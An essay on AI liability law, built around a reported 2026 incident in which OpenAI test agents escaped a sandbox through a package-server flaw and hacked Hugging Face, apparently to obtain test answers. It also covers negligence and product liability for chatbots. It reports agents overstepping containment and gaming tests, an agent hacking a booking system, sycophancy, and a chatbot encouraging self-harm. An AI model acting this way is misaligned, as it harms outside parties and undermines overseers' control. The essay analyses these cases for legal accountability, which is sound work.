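# Are AI companies ordinary firms that cut corners, or makers of uniquely dangerous systems?

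## What the dispute is about

In July 2026, software agents running on models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got out of a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts more than a million AI models and datasets. Many commentators saw this as a machine out of control. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, published in the legal magazine Lawfare on 29 July, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) blamed a badly run test and argued that AI companies are "ordinary firms that cut corners".

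Her phrase takes a side in a wider dispute about how the law should treat the makers of advanced AI when their systems harm someone. On the ordinary-firm view, AI safety failures are mainly corporate carelessness that familiar kinds of law can handle. On the special-danger view, advanced AI systems carry serious risks that remain even when their makers take reasonable care. Legislators who hold the first view will want firms to follow good practice and pay when they don't, while those who hold the second may doubt that good practice is enough.

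### A test with some safeguards off

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The break-in at Hugging Face involved two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public, and the other was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A model by itself only produces output, such as text. It becomes an agent when a developer gives it tools (a command line, a web browser, a way to install software) and lets it take many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Hugging Face counted tens of thousands of automated actions over a single weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

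Developers test risky agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching outside systems. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, counts sandboxes among the foundational tools of AI safety. A sandbox may not be fully isolated, because agents often need resources from outside. In its public disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its agents had no direct internet access but could install software packages through an in-house server, which fetched the packages for them. The agents used that server to get out of the sandbox.

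The last term is capability evaluation, a test of the most a model can do, whether or not its maker would let customers use it that way. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find a security flaw in software and turn it into a working attack. In its commercial products, OpenAI has its models refuse such dangerous requests and runs separate programs, called classifiers, to detect and block them. With those safeguards on, a hacking test would largely measure refusals. The developer would learn little about what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards, and therefore about how strong they need to be. OpenAI explained in a technical report in August that it disables some of the safeguards during such tests for this reason.

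Relaxing the model's safeguards makes containment depend more on the sandbox. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said in Mother Jones' *OpenAI hacking fiasco exposes "deeply insufficient" system to protect the public* (2026) that "all of the safeguards had been removed". That slightly overstates the change, because the network restrictions and some security monitoring stayed in place, but she was right that the agents were doing the type of thing the test asked of them. People already disagree about whether OpenAI was careless to relax the safeguards. Branch lists the decision among the company choices that made the break-in a "foreseeable governance failure". The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, doubts that the decision was unreasonable, given what OpenAI knew at the time and the benefits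 of testing a less constrained model.

### Klonick's argument

Klonick sorts the public reactions by how they explained the incident. Admirers of the technology said it happened because OpenAI's models are very good. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the victim, found it "quite mind-blowing" that the agents had done it all autonomously. People concerned with existential risk, the possibility that AI could end humanity or ruin its future, gave the same explanation but were appalled. Andrea Miotti of the nonprofit ControlAI renewed a call for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI. Some security specialists instead said OpenAI had done its job badly. Dan Guido of the firm Trail of Bits saw a failure of containment at a time when OpenAI had switched the "safeties" off. Jake Williams of IANS Research remarked that saying a model escaped its sandbox may simply be admitting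 that you built the sandbox wrong.

Klonick sides with the specialists. She also reads OpenAI's disclosure of an "unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" as both an apology and an advertisement from a company about to sell shares to the public. OpenAI made the victim, Hugging Face, a customer by enrolling it in a programme for trusted users of OpenAI's cybersecurity tools.

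She calls the pattern criti-hype, a term introduced in 2021 by Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, summarizes it as criticism that "both needs and feeds the hype" about a technology. Its example is emotion recognition, software that supposedly detects what people feel. Senator Jeff Merkley warned that governments could use it to pick out dissidents with great accuracy. People who give such warnings accept the manufacturers' claim that the software works, and may speed its adoption in fields such as hiring, where a ban on using it to police protests would protect nobody.

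The comparison with OpenAI is imperfect, because emotion recognition may not work at all, whereas Hugging Face had detected a real intrusion and published an account of it five days before OpenAI admitted its part. Criti-hype can explain the tone of OpenAI's announcement, but it is no reason to doubt the abilities the agents showed, and Klonick does not claim that it is. She rejects the idea that OpenAI staged the break-in for publicity and concedes that safety researchers, who had warned of this scenario for years, "can plausibly claim vindication".

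Klonick worries that lawmakers will accept the company's framing along with the facts. The day after the disclosure, two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, presented the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to build the means to shut their systems down. Klonick objects that a kill switch is a remedy for a machine that is too powerful, while the failures she sees in July are those of a company that disabled its own safeguards, got its containment wrong and exposed an outsider to harm with nobody supervising. She also thinks that rules, such as those behind website cookie notices, are very hard to undo once chosen. She therefore wants Congress to start with the firms' practices, using measures such as incident reporting, audits and liability rules.

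Two days before her article appeared, Casey Newton had answered the same view in *A big week for AI denialism*, published in his technology newsletter, Platformer. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, accepts that talk of a model's values and intentions can absolve the people who built it. But he argues that a laboratory can be responsible for its models even if they are "not fully under the control of their makers". OpenAI was responsible for leaving its agents unattended for days, but nobody programmed them to attack another firm. Training had shaped them to achieve objectives, and they are going to ever greater lengths to do so.

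Newton also calls the marketing theory ridiculous, because a company that loses control of its models and fails to notice for days has more to lose than to gain. This is a good answer to people who thought the break-in was a stunt, but it hardly addresses Klonick's complaint, which is about how the incident was told. Kahn and Forlini (2026) had already allowed for both readings in their Fortune article, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, which called the disclosure "an alarming admission" and "a subtle brag".

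The remaining dispute is about control. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) restated the ordinary-firm view in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* in November, by which time a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries. They describe a series of conventional safeguard failures, find no evidence that the agents "could not be controlled", and warn that investigators who start from the model's behaviour may end up making the company's defence for it. The warning seems sound, but "control" has two meanings here. OpenAI's managers had control in the sense that they could have stopped the agents by ending the test. That does not mean anyone knew how to build agents that would have stayed inside the sandbox without intervention, and Newton says this second kind of control is missing.

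### Three claims in one phrase

The phrase "ordinary firms that cut corners" combines at least three claims, and people who accept one often reject another.

Part of the dispute is the causal claim that ordinary precautions would have prevented the failures. Investigators can test this, at least roughly, by finding a missing precaution and asking whether it would have worked. OpenAI ran a similar test after the break-in. It reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that its ChatGPT customers get, and found that the agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold. This result favours the causal claim, though the experiments were preliminary and OpenAI was testing its own systems. Even the reduced tendency can still matter when thousands of agents are running.

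Another claim is that existing liability law can deal with such failures. Negligence is failing to take the care that a reasonable person or firm would take, and thereby harming someone to whom the defendant owed care. Under product liability, makers and sellers are responsible for harm caused by defects in their products. Strict liability is liability for harm regardless of how careful the defendant was. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) gives the example of blasting with dynamite, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected despite every precaution.

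Writers' views on the law do not follow from their views on the danger. Klonick lists the lack of "clear liability" among the problems that the break-in exposed, so she holds the causal claim firmly and the legal one only in part. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, also treats the harm as preventable, and wants a new corporate crime to deal with it. Porcaro thinks that advanced AI creates risks nobody can fully remove, but finds an answer in existing American tort law, which applies strict liability to unusually dangerous activities. Weil would use the same doctrine. He expects negligence to be hard to prove, because the injured party would first have to establish what counts as reasonable care in containing a frontier model.

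The remaining claim is a forecast that future failures will be of the same kind. Klonick's advice to Congress depends on this forecast, because her evidence comes from one month in 2026 and her advice is about the years ahead. "AI as normal technology" relies on a similar forecast. Her point about rules that are hard to undo also applies to rules designed around safeguards. If later systems can get past well-built safeguards, those rules will be as hard to replace as any others.

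Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for AI developers, told Kahn and Forlini that still more powerful agents are coming soon and that society does not know how to build them fully safely. Weil draws attention to the agents' goal. All the evidence suggests that they pursued only the test answers, and once they were out of the sandbox, only the narrowness of that goal still limited what they did. Anyone who forecasts more of the same is assuming that goals will stay narrow, or that containment will improve at least as fast as the agents do.

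### Careless firms and dangerous systems

The ordinary-firm view starts from how a company behaved, and the special-danger view starts from how much risk would remain if it behaved well. Both can therefore be partly true of the same event. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, accept both. They call the companies' testing procedures "dangerously inadequate" and trace the underlying danger to alignment, the problem of getting models to do what their developers intend, which they regard as technically unsolved.

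| | Ordinary danger: reasonable care removes most of the serious risk | Special danger: serious risk remains under reasonable care |
|---|---|---|
| Careless firm | Known precautions would have prevented the harm. Klonick and Nguyen and colleagues read the July break-in this way. | The firm skipped precautions, and taking them would still have left a serious risk. This is closest to Newton in Platformer and to MacCarthy and Beier. |
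| Careful firm | An accident of the sort that any industry has now and then. | The firm did what one could reasonably ask and the harm came anyway. Weil leans towards this reading. |

So finding that an AI company was careless is not evidence against the view that its systems are uniquely dangerous. If a company skips ordinary precautions and harm follows, outsiders learn very little about what would have happened if it had taken them.

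Whether a company was careless is easier to settle than whether its systems are uniquely dangerous. Carelessness can be shown by a known, affordable precaution that the company did not take, or by an alarm that staff did not act on. There is some evidence of both. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. Slabe recounts that Anthropic, after reviewing its own tests, reported three intrusions from environments that were not sealed "due to a misunderstanding". Mundane causes that recur across companies fit the ordinary-firm view well. Showing that the danger itself is ordinary would also require evidence that incidents become rarer as firms adopt standard containment, even as the models grow more capable.

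The strongest evidence that AI systems are uniquely dangerous would be a serious failure at a firm that independent experts had judged careful beforehand. Misbehaviour by AI systems that persists after developers train against it, or that they cannot reliably detect, would also support this view.

Some facts fit either reading. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the package server. Weil takes this as a sign that risk remains even with reasonable care, since OpenAI had written rules against such conduct, trained its models to follow them and restricted the network. A security engineer could reply that a sandbox should not depend on one program being free of flaws. The later record strengthens that reply. According to OpenAI, agents had already broken into the same server software in late June, and the company resumed its hacking tests on 7 July after repairs, one day before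 agents began to exploit a different flaw in the software. OpenAI published this sequence after Weil and Klonick wrote, and it makes the company look more careless than Weil supposed, though it does not show whether a better sandbox would have contained the agents.

That would require somebody to examine the safeguards independently. Nguyen and colleagues point out that nearly all public knowledge of the break-in comes from OpenAI, Hugging Face and one outside review by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. The reviewers did not assess how effective the safeguards were.

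## How negligence law would judge an AI developer

If an AI agent harms someone in the United States today, the victim's lawyer will probably begin with negligence. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls negligence the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law (a tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation). In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo says that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see the technology as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show that the company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

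To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must prove five things: the defendant owed them a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach was the factual cause of the harm, it was also the proximate cause (the connection was close enough for the law to recognise), and the harm is of a kind that the law compensates. Judges developed these rules case by case, mostly long before AI, and have hardly begun to apply them to AI agents.

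### Duty

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) describe a duty of care to everyone the developer foreseeably puts at risk. That can include non-customers, such as a company harmed by an agent that gets out of a test the company never agreed to take part in.

The judge decides whether a developer owed a duty of care, so a developer that wins on this point may never face a jury. Judges sometimes find no duty because they fear the effect on ordinary commerce. Ramakrishnan mentions that car dealers have no duty to check that their customers hold a driving licence, even though some unlicensed buyer will foreseeably hurt somebody. A court could protect the sale of general-purpose AI models in the same way, at least for some uses.

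In some states, judges also ask at this stage whether the harm was foreseeable, and a judge who describes the harm very narrowly can end the case there. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, considers this the most urgent point for reform. He wants those courts to accept as foreseeable the general category of harm, which is that autonomous agents may physically injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Courts would consider the details of the particular accident later, under breach and proximate cause. This change is modest because it would let more plaintiffs reach a jury without deciding who wins, and he proposes it only for personal injury.

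### Breach and the Hand test

The best-known test for breach comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, carrying flour, was moored with several other barges at a busy Manhattan pier. Men from a tug adjusted its lines, the barges broke loose, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in its hull. Two tugs with pumps were close by, but the bargee, the man in charge of the *Anna C*, had been ashore for 21 hours. Nobody noticed the leak, and the barge sank.

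Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving her unattended. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

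B < P × L

Most precautions lower a risk without removing it, so we have to compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it prevents. Suppose a developer's agents have a 10% chance each year of breaking into another company during hacking tests and causing a $50 million loss, and that paying people $2 million a year to watch the agents would lower that chance to 2%. Monitoring would then reduce the expected yearly loss from $5 million to $1 million. Because this $4 million reduction is greater than the $2 million cost, a developer that doesn't monitor its agents is in breach.

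If the break-in would cause a loss of only $20 million, the same monitoring saves 8% of that, or $1.6 million, which is less than the monitoring costs. A developer that leaves it out is therefore not negligent, and if the break-in happens, the victim bears the whole $20 million. In this example, leaving out the monitoring is negligent only if the loss would exceed $25 million.

The burden can include benefits lost to other people as well as the developer's own expenses. Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because it lets judges consider these benefits, such as a useful medical answer from a chatbot. He argues that developers might withdraw services that do more good than harm if they had to pay for every harm while the public enjoyed much of the benefit.

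Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for frontier agents. Suppose experts can only say that monitoring would cut the yearly chance of a break-in by 0.1 to 8 percentage points, and that a break-in would cause a loss of $5 million to $5 billion. The expected saving is then between $5,000 and $400 million a year, which is too wide a range to show whether monitoring is worth $2 million. The plaintiff has the burden of proof, so a jury that cannot tell should find for the developer.

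Uncertainty about the probability of harm matters less when the precaution is cheap. If a break-in could cost $1 billion, monitoring that costs $2 million a year pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of a break-in by 0.2 percentage points, and jurors may be confident that it would without knowing the true probability. But a six-month product delay that costs $500 million would have to cut the chance by 50 points. A plaintiff will therefore find it easier to attack a failure to monitor a test or read an alarm than the decision to build a powerful model at all, so negligence law works best on the failures that the ordinary-firm view emphasises.

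Hand put no numbers into his formula. He considered the short January days and the wartime traffic, with tugs constantly moving barges, and noted that the bargee had made up a story to explain his absence. He decided only that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight. A jury in an AI case would probably reason similarly, considering how capable the agents were, what they could access and how long they ran unsupervised.

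### Custom and the company's own records

A developer may argue that no other AI company monitored its agents any better. Hand (1932) dealt with this defence in *The T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Norfolk to New York when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast that would have led prudent masters to take shelter. The tugs missed it because their only radios were the masters' private sets, which were out of order. Most tug owners on that coast did not supply radios.

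Hand still held the tug owner liable. He wrote that common practice is usually good evidence of reasonable care, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and "courts must in the end say what is required". Because suitable radios were cheap and fairly reliable, and one line of tugs already carried them, Hand concluded that this line was right and "the others too slack".

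The last point could hurt a frontier developer, because it has only a handful of close competitors. If one of them monitors its agents in real time, a plaintiff can ask why the others did not. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer for the research organisation RAND, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) warn developers that falling short of the industry's leading safety practices can increase their exposure to liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that breaching a statute or an industry standard can be evidence of negligence.

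Custom still helps defendants in practice. Even in *Carroll Towing*, Hand left open whether a bargee might spend the night ashore if that was the custom of the harbour. A developer that follows the best existing practice has a good but not complete defence, and in a young industry jurors may find it hard to imagine better practice.

A company's own documents can help plaintiffs. Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they will test for and the safeguards they will then apply. A company whose framework lists autonomous hacking as a serious risk can hardly claim that no reasonable developer would have thought of it. A jury can also measure the company's conduct against its framework, though breaking the framework is not automatically negligent, because a company may promise more than reasonable care requires.

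Warnings from staff are stronger evidence, because they show that someone actually foresaw the danger. According to a New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express, OpenAI ignored concerns that employees had raised about its security when testing models. Logs can show when the first sign of trouble appeared and whether anyone acted on it. Other evidence comes from the industry as a whole. Ramakrishnan quotes a METR report from May 2026, two months before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In it, AI companies said they had seen models get around constraints and take "reckless excessive measures" to complete difficult tasks.

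Relying on such records has a drawback. Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, even though the public depends on them to discover those risks. A plaintiff can argue that failing to investigate was itself negligent, but must then show what an investigation would have found.

### Factual cause

The plaintiff must next prove that the missing precaution would have prevented or reduced the harm. In the case of the *Anna C*, Hand found that the bargee's absence did not cause the barges to break loose, because the men who adjusted the lines would have ignored any protest from him. But it did contribute to the sinking, because a man on board would have found the leak and called the tugs. The owner therefore recovered all of the damage from the collision but only two-thirds of the loss from the sinking. Similarly,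 someone monitoring AI agents might be too late to stop an escape but still in time to prevent most of the damage.

A plaintiff can prove breach and still fail to prove causation. In the monitoring example, lowering the chance of a break-in from 10% to 2% would prevent eight out of ten break-ins, so monitoring would probably have prevented the one the plaintiff suffered. Suppose instead that monitoring lowers the chance only to 6%, and that a break-in would cause a $100 million loss. The developer should still have paid for it, because $2 million of monitoring would reduce the expected loss by $4 million. But it would prevent only four out of ten break-ins, and the plaintiff must show that it would more likely than not have prevented this one.

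Causation is harder to prove if AI systems are uniquely dangerous. The more capable AI agents are of getting past ordinary safeguards, the more plausibly a careless developer can argue that better safeguards would have failed too.

### "Nobody foresaw this"

Proximate cause limits liability to harm that was a foreseeable consequence of the defendant's conduct. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, complains that writers on AI liability have largely sidestepped causation. She distinguishes capability failures, in which a system malfunctions, from alignment failures, in which it has goals other than the ones people gave it. A delivery robot failing to see a kerb is a familiar kind of accident. An agent attacking a stranger's servers to do well on a test is much odder, and the developer's lawyers will argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

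Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how it is described. Abungu expects plaintiffs to describe the risk in general terms and developers to stress the particular chain of events. In general terms, the July break-in involved hacking agents getting out of a test and hacking someone, which is easy to foresee. But probably nobody foresaw the full chain of events, in which the agents found an unknown flaw in a package server, guessed that another company might hold the answers to their test, and broke in to get them.

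Several scholars favour describing the risk in general terms. Abungu reports that Weil would hold developers liable if they could reasonably anticipate the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Maarten Herbosch thinks it is enough for the category of harm to be foreseeable. Hand reasoned similarly about the *Anna C*. He wrote that every vessel breaks from its moorings at some time, and he did not ask whether her owner could have predicted the damage from the tanker's propeller.

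But the description cannot be too general. If "AI may cause harm" were specific enough, every accident would be foreseeable and proximate cause would no longer limit liability. This is partly why Abungu keeps a detailed examination of the facts at the later stages.

He also gives a moral argument for leaning towards the plaintiff. He argues that opacity and unpredictability result from developers' choices to put performance ahead of making models people can interpret and predict, and are not inherent in advanced AI, so developers should not escape liability by pointing to them. But no developer can choose a transparent model with the abilities of a frontier model, because nobody knows how to build one. His argument is more convincing about autonomy, because developers do decide which tools an agent gets, how long it runs and whether anyone monitors it.

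The foreseeability defence will also weaken over time. Calo told the New York Times that a negligence case could be hard to build the first time a model behaves in a particular harmful way. By that reasoning, a developer whose model later does the same thing has a weaker defence. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a note the London law firm published two days after OpenAI's disclosure, predicts that the next organisation in this position may struggle to plead ignorance, given the attention the break-in received.

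### When somebody else intervened

When AI causes harm, people other than the developer are often involved, and the developer may blame them. Axios describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The user set the task but did not ask for a hack. In a case like this, the model's maker, a cloud provider and a company that customised the agent may each have contributed to the harm. Courts can divide responsibility among several defendants.

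Developers have their best argument when a user deliberately does wrong. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. He finds it implausible that the developer should be liable merely for releasing a model that teaches well. He also describes a university that carelessly retrains a developer's model for medical diagnosis and harms a patient. The university may well be liable, but he sees no reason to hold the developer liable too, unless the developer had cause to suspect the university would be careless.

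Some people in the industry go further and would hold only the makers of specific applications responsible. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to say that developers should never answer for misuse, and he is right in at least some cases. A company that protects its model poorly against theft can hardly excuse itself by blaming the thief, because the precaution it neglected was meant to stop thieves.

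The defence is weakest when the developer was running the agent itself. No customer has intervened, and the company cannot pass the blame to the agent, because the agent is not a legal person. California passed a law in 2025 that stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence to civil liability, though they can still argue that they took reasonable care.

### Damage that is purely economic

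A hacked company may spend heavily on investigators and new security even though nobody was hurt and no equipment broke. It would struggle to recover those costs from an AI developer, because American courts recognise a duty to avoid purely economic or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. The rule is formally part of duty, but it depends on the type of loss, so a plaintiff can lose even when the developer was obviously careless.

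Ramakrishnan calls the result a "remedial black hole". In one of his examples, a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a consumer. In another, a chatbot holds sexualised conversations with a child, who suffers severe distress. A human who did these things could be liable for an intentional wrong, but the model cannot be. Under ordinary negligence doctrine, the developer owes no duty to prevent either kind of loss.

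His solution is to borrow from the law on deliberate wrongs. Developers would have a duty to take care not to release agents that do things, such as hacking, that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. Judges would have to extend this duty beyond released agents to cover a break-in during an internal test. That would fit his broader argument, since he prefers negligence to product liability partly because negligence covers what developers do with models inside the company. But he is proposing a change in the law, and a company that sued today could not count on it.

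At the end of September, a nonprofit sued OpenAI over the July break-in under California's unfair competition law rather than for negligence. It is the first lawsuit over the break-in that the New York Times mentions.

### Proof against an opaque system

Modern AI models consist of vast arrays of numbers that even their makers largely cannot interpret, so a plaintiff may be unable to explain why an agent did what it did. A negligence claim often doesn't require that explanation, because the question is whether the company was careless. Much of the evidence of carelessness is in emails, test plans and staffing records, which a plaintiff can demand before trial. For example, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, which they could do without explaining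 how the model works.

Sometimes the accident itself is evidence of negligence. Lior told Axios that courts "need not always pierce the black box to assign liability". If a self-driving car runs a red light, she said, a court may infer fault from the circumstances without access to the underlying data. Lawyers call this inference *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". It applies to accidents that do not ordinarily happen unless someone was negligent.

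Ramakrishnan would develop the idea into a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, such as by encouraging a user to kill himself, the jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of breach. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. He does not extend this to every harmful answer. A medical chatbot that makes up plainly false information has malfunctioned, but if it suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, a careful developer may not have been able to prevent the error.

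Whether the inference is sound depends on whether the ordinary-firm view or the special-danger view is right. Suppose that agents escape from careless developers in 10% of years and from careful ones in 2%. An escape is five times as likely at a careless developer, so it is good evidence of carelessness. If careful developers suffered escapes in 8% of years, an escape would be only 1.25 times as likely at a careless one and would be weak evidence of carelessness. So the more dangerous one thinks the systems are in careful hands, the less one can infer from the accident alone. Ramakrishnan's stronger version reduces this problem, because a careful developer could produce its records and win.

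### Why computer-crime laws fit badly

Breaking into another company's servers is normally a crime, but the main hacking offences require intent, so the question of reasonable care still matters. Under section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, the offender must intend to secure unauthorised access. The law firm Mishcon de Reya doubts anyone at OpenAI had that intent. It thinks the agents' actions would probably fall under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if a human had carried them out, but no individual operator directed them.

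Prosecutors therefore cannot charge the agent that gained the access, because it is not a person, and they cannot combine its act with the intention of employees who meant only to run a test. The Indian Express reports that an Australian official, speaking after OpenAI's agents had got into a government system, said liability must rest on what the agent's maker, or whoever gave it its task, had intended. When an agent disobeys its instructions, nobody may have intended the harm, and the result may be what Calo calls "victims without perpetrators".

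A company that kept running such tests after several break-ins would be reckless, because it would know of the danger and accept it, but it would still not want its agents to break in. Mishcon de Reya therefore asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can do real harm to other people's computers. Slabe's proposed corporate crime would fill a similar gap. Unless legislators create such an offence, a developer whose agents do what would be a crime for a human may be liable only for carelessness.

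## How product liability applies to AI systems

In a negligence case, an injured person has to show that the developer was careless. Under strict product liability, which American courts developed in the 1960s, the person only has to show that the product was defective when it left the maker's hands and that the defect caused the injury. Bystanders can sue as well as buyers, so the rule could protect someone attacked by a chatbot's user. How much strict liability helps a plaintiff depends on the kind of defect.

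### Three kinds of defect

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a hairline crack in one bottle out of a million. The maker is liable for it even if its quality control was excellent. Digital copies are practically identical, so AI models rarely have such defects, though a corrupted file or a server running the wrong version might count. Developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, and a bolder plaintiff could argue that a model which coaches a user towards suicide departs from that design. If a court agreed, the developer would be liable however careful it had been. But every copy of the model has the same tendency, so judges will probably treat it as a design defect.

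A design defect is a flaw in a product's plan that makes every copy unreasonably dangerous. The private chatbot lawsuits mostly allege this kind of defect.

The remaining kind of defect is a failure to warn. A maker must give reasonable warnings about risks it can foresee, and parents suing chatbot companies say that nobody told them of the danger to their children. The plaintiff usually has to show what the company knew or should have known, so internal records matter much as they do in a negligence case. The plaintiff must also show that a warning would have changed the outcome, and a notice on the user's screen would not protect a stranger whom the user attacks.

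### Two tests for a bad design

Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in a foreseeable way. Florida's Supreme Court reaffirmed this test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide*, a 2015 asbestos case. The test suits some chatbot cases well. Few people know how ChatGPT works, but hardly any parent expects a homework helper to discuss nooses with a 16-year-old. The test is less useful when consumers have no settled expectations, as with an agent that runs for days on its own. It may also protect people less over time, because consumers who hear about dangerous chatbots come to expect less safety.

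Under the risk-utility test, the jury compares the dangers of the design with its benefits. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law many courts follow, adopted a demanding version in 1998. It requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a change the maker could have made at acceptable cost to reduce the danger. This is close to Hand's test for breach, so "strict" liability for design is often much like negligence. The main difference is that a jury can find the design defective even if the staff who built the product behaved reasonably.

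California law is more favorable to plaintiffs. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a loader operator injured by falling lumber, the state's Supreme Court allowed a plaintiff to win under either test. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This could matter a great deal for AI, because the company holds nearly all the data about how its model behaves, and many of the suits over ChatGPT are in San Francisco.

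The view that AI systems are uniquely dangerous can weaken the case of a plaintiff who has to offer an alternative design. If nobody knows how to build a safer model with similar abilities, there may be no alternative to offer. American law has long had a category of "unavoidably unsafe" products. The standard example is the early rabies vaccine, which could have terrible side effects but protected people from a fatal disease. Such a product is not defective if its maker prepares it properly and gives adequate warnings. A developer could claim the same status for a model that is very useful but can't be fully controlled. The 1998 rules have an exception for products so dangerous and of so little use that the plaintiff doesn't have to offer an alternative, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is unlikely to fall under it.

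### What a safer chatbot would look like

For the harms in the present lawsuits, plaintiffs can propose alternatives. The suits filed in California in November 2025 demand that ChatGPT end conversations about self-harm and alert an emergency contact when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, make a similar complaint in a suit filed in October 2026. They allege that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he did so, and that it alerted neither them nor the authorities, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

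A company that has made some of these changes will find it hard to call them impossible. OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s after a family sued, Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. Federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective, but if the company denies that the change was feasible, plaintiffs can use the improvement to show that it was. California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that juries in strict liability cases may consider later improvements more freely.

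Another alternative is a model that flatters less. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so a model can learn to agree with whatever the user believes. To reduce this tendency, which researchers call sycophancy, a developer can change how it rewards answers and test, before release, how the model responds to someone with obvious delusions. OpenAI showed that it has some control over the trait in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then its main model, after users complained that the chatbot had become absurdly flattering. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general warned AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, after which even a company that had missed the problem could not easily claim ignorance.

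Whether an alternative design is reasonable depends on its side effects. Suppose that 100 out of every million conversations involve someone in real danger, and that a classifier catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It will flag about 5,000 harmless conversations, so only about one alarm in 57 is real. If each alarm displays a helpline number, the false ones do little harm. If each alarm ends the conversation, some distressed people may lose the only listener they had, and if each one brings the police, the false alarms could do serious harm. A plaintiff therefore has a better case when asking for mild interventions on weak evidence and drastic ones only on strong evidence.

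It is harder to prove that a less flattering model would have saved a particular person, because sycophancy affects months of conversation rather than a single answer. Lawyers will have to work out how a different model would have replied, and how the user would have responded to it.

### Is a chatbot a product at all?

Strict product liability covers products, not services or ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* when picking mushrooms became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable for it. The court suggested that software that fails to do its job might be different. But in *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that a risk-scoring algorithm was not a product. New Jersey judges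 had used the algorithm when deciding whom to release before trial.

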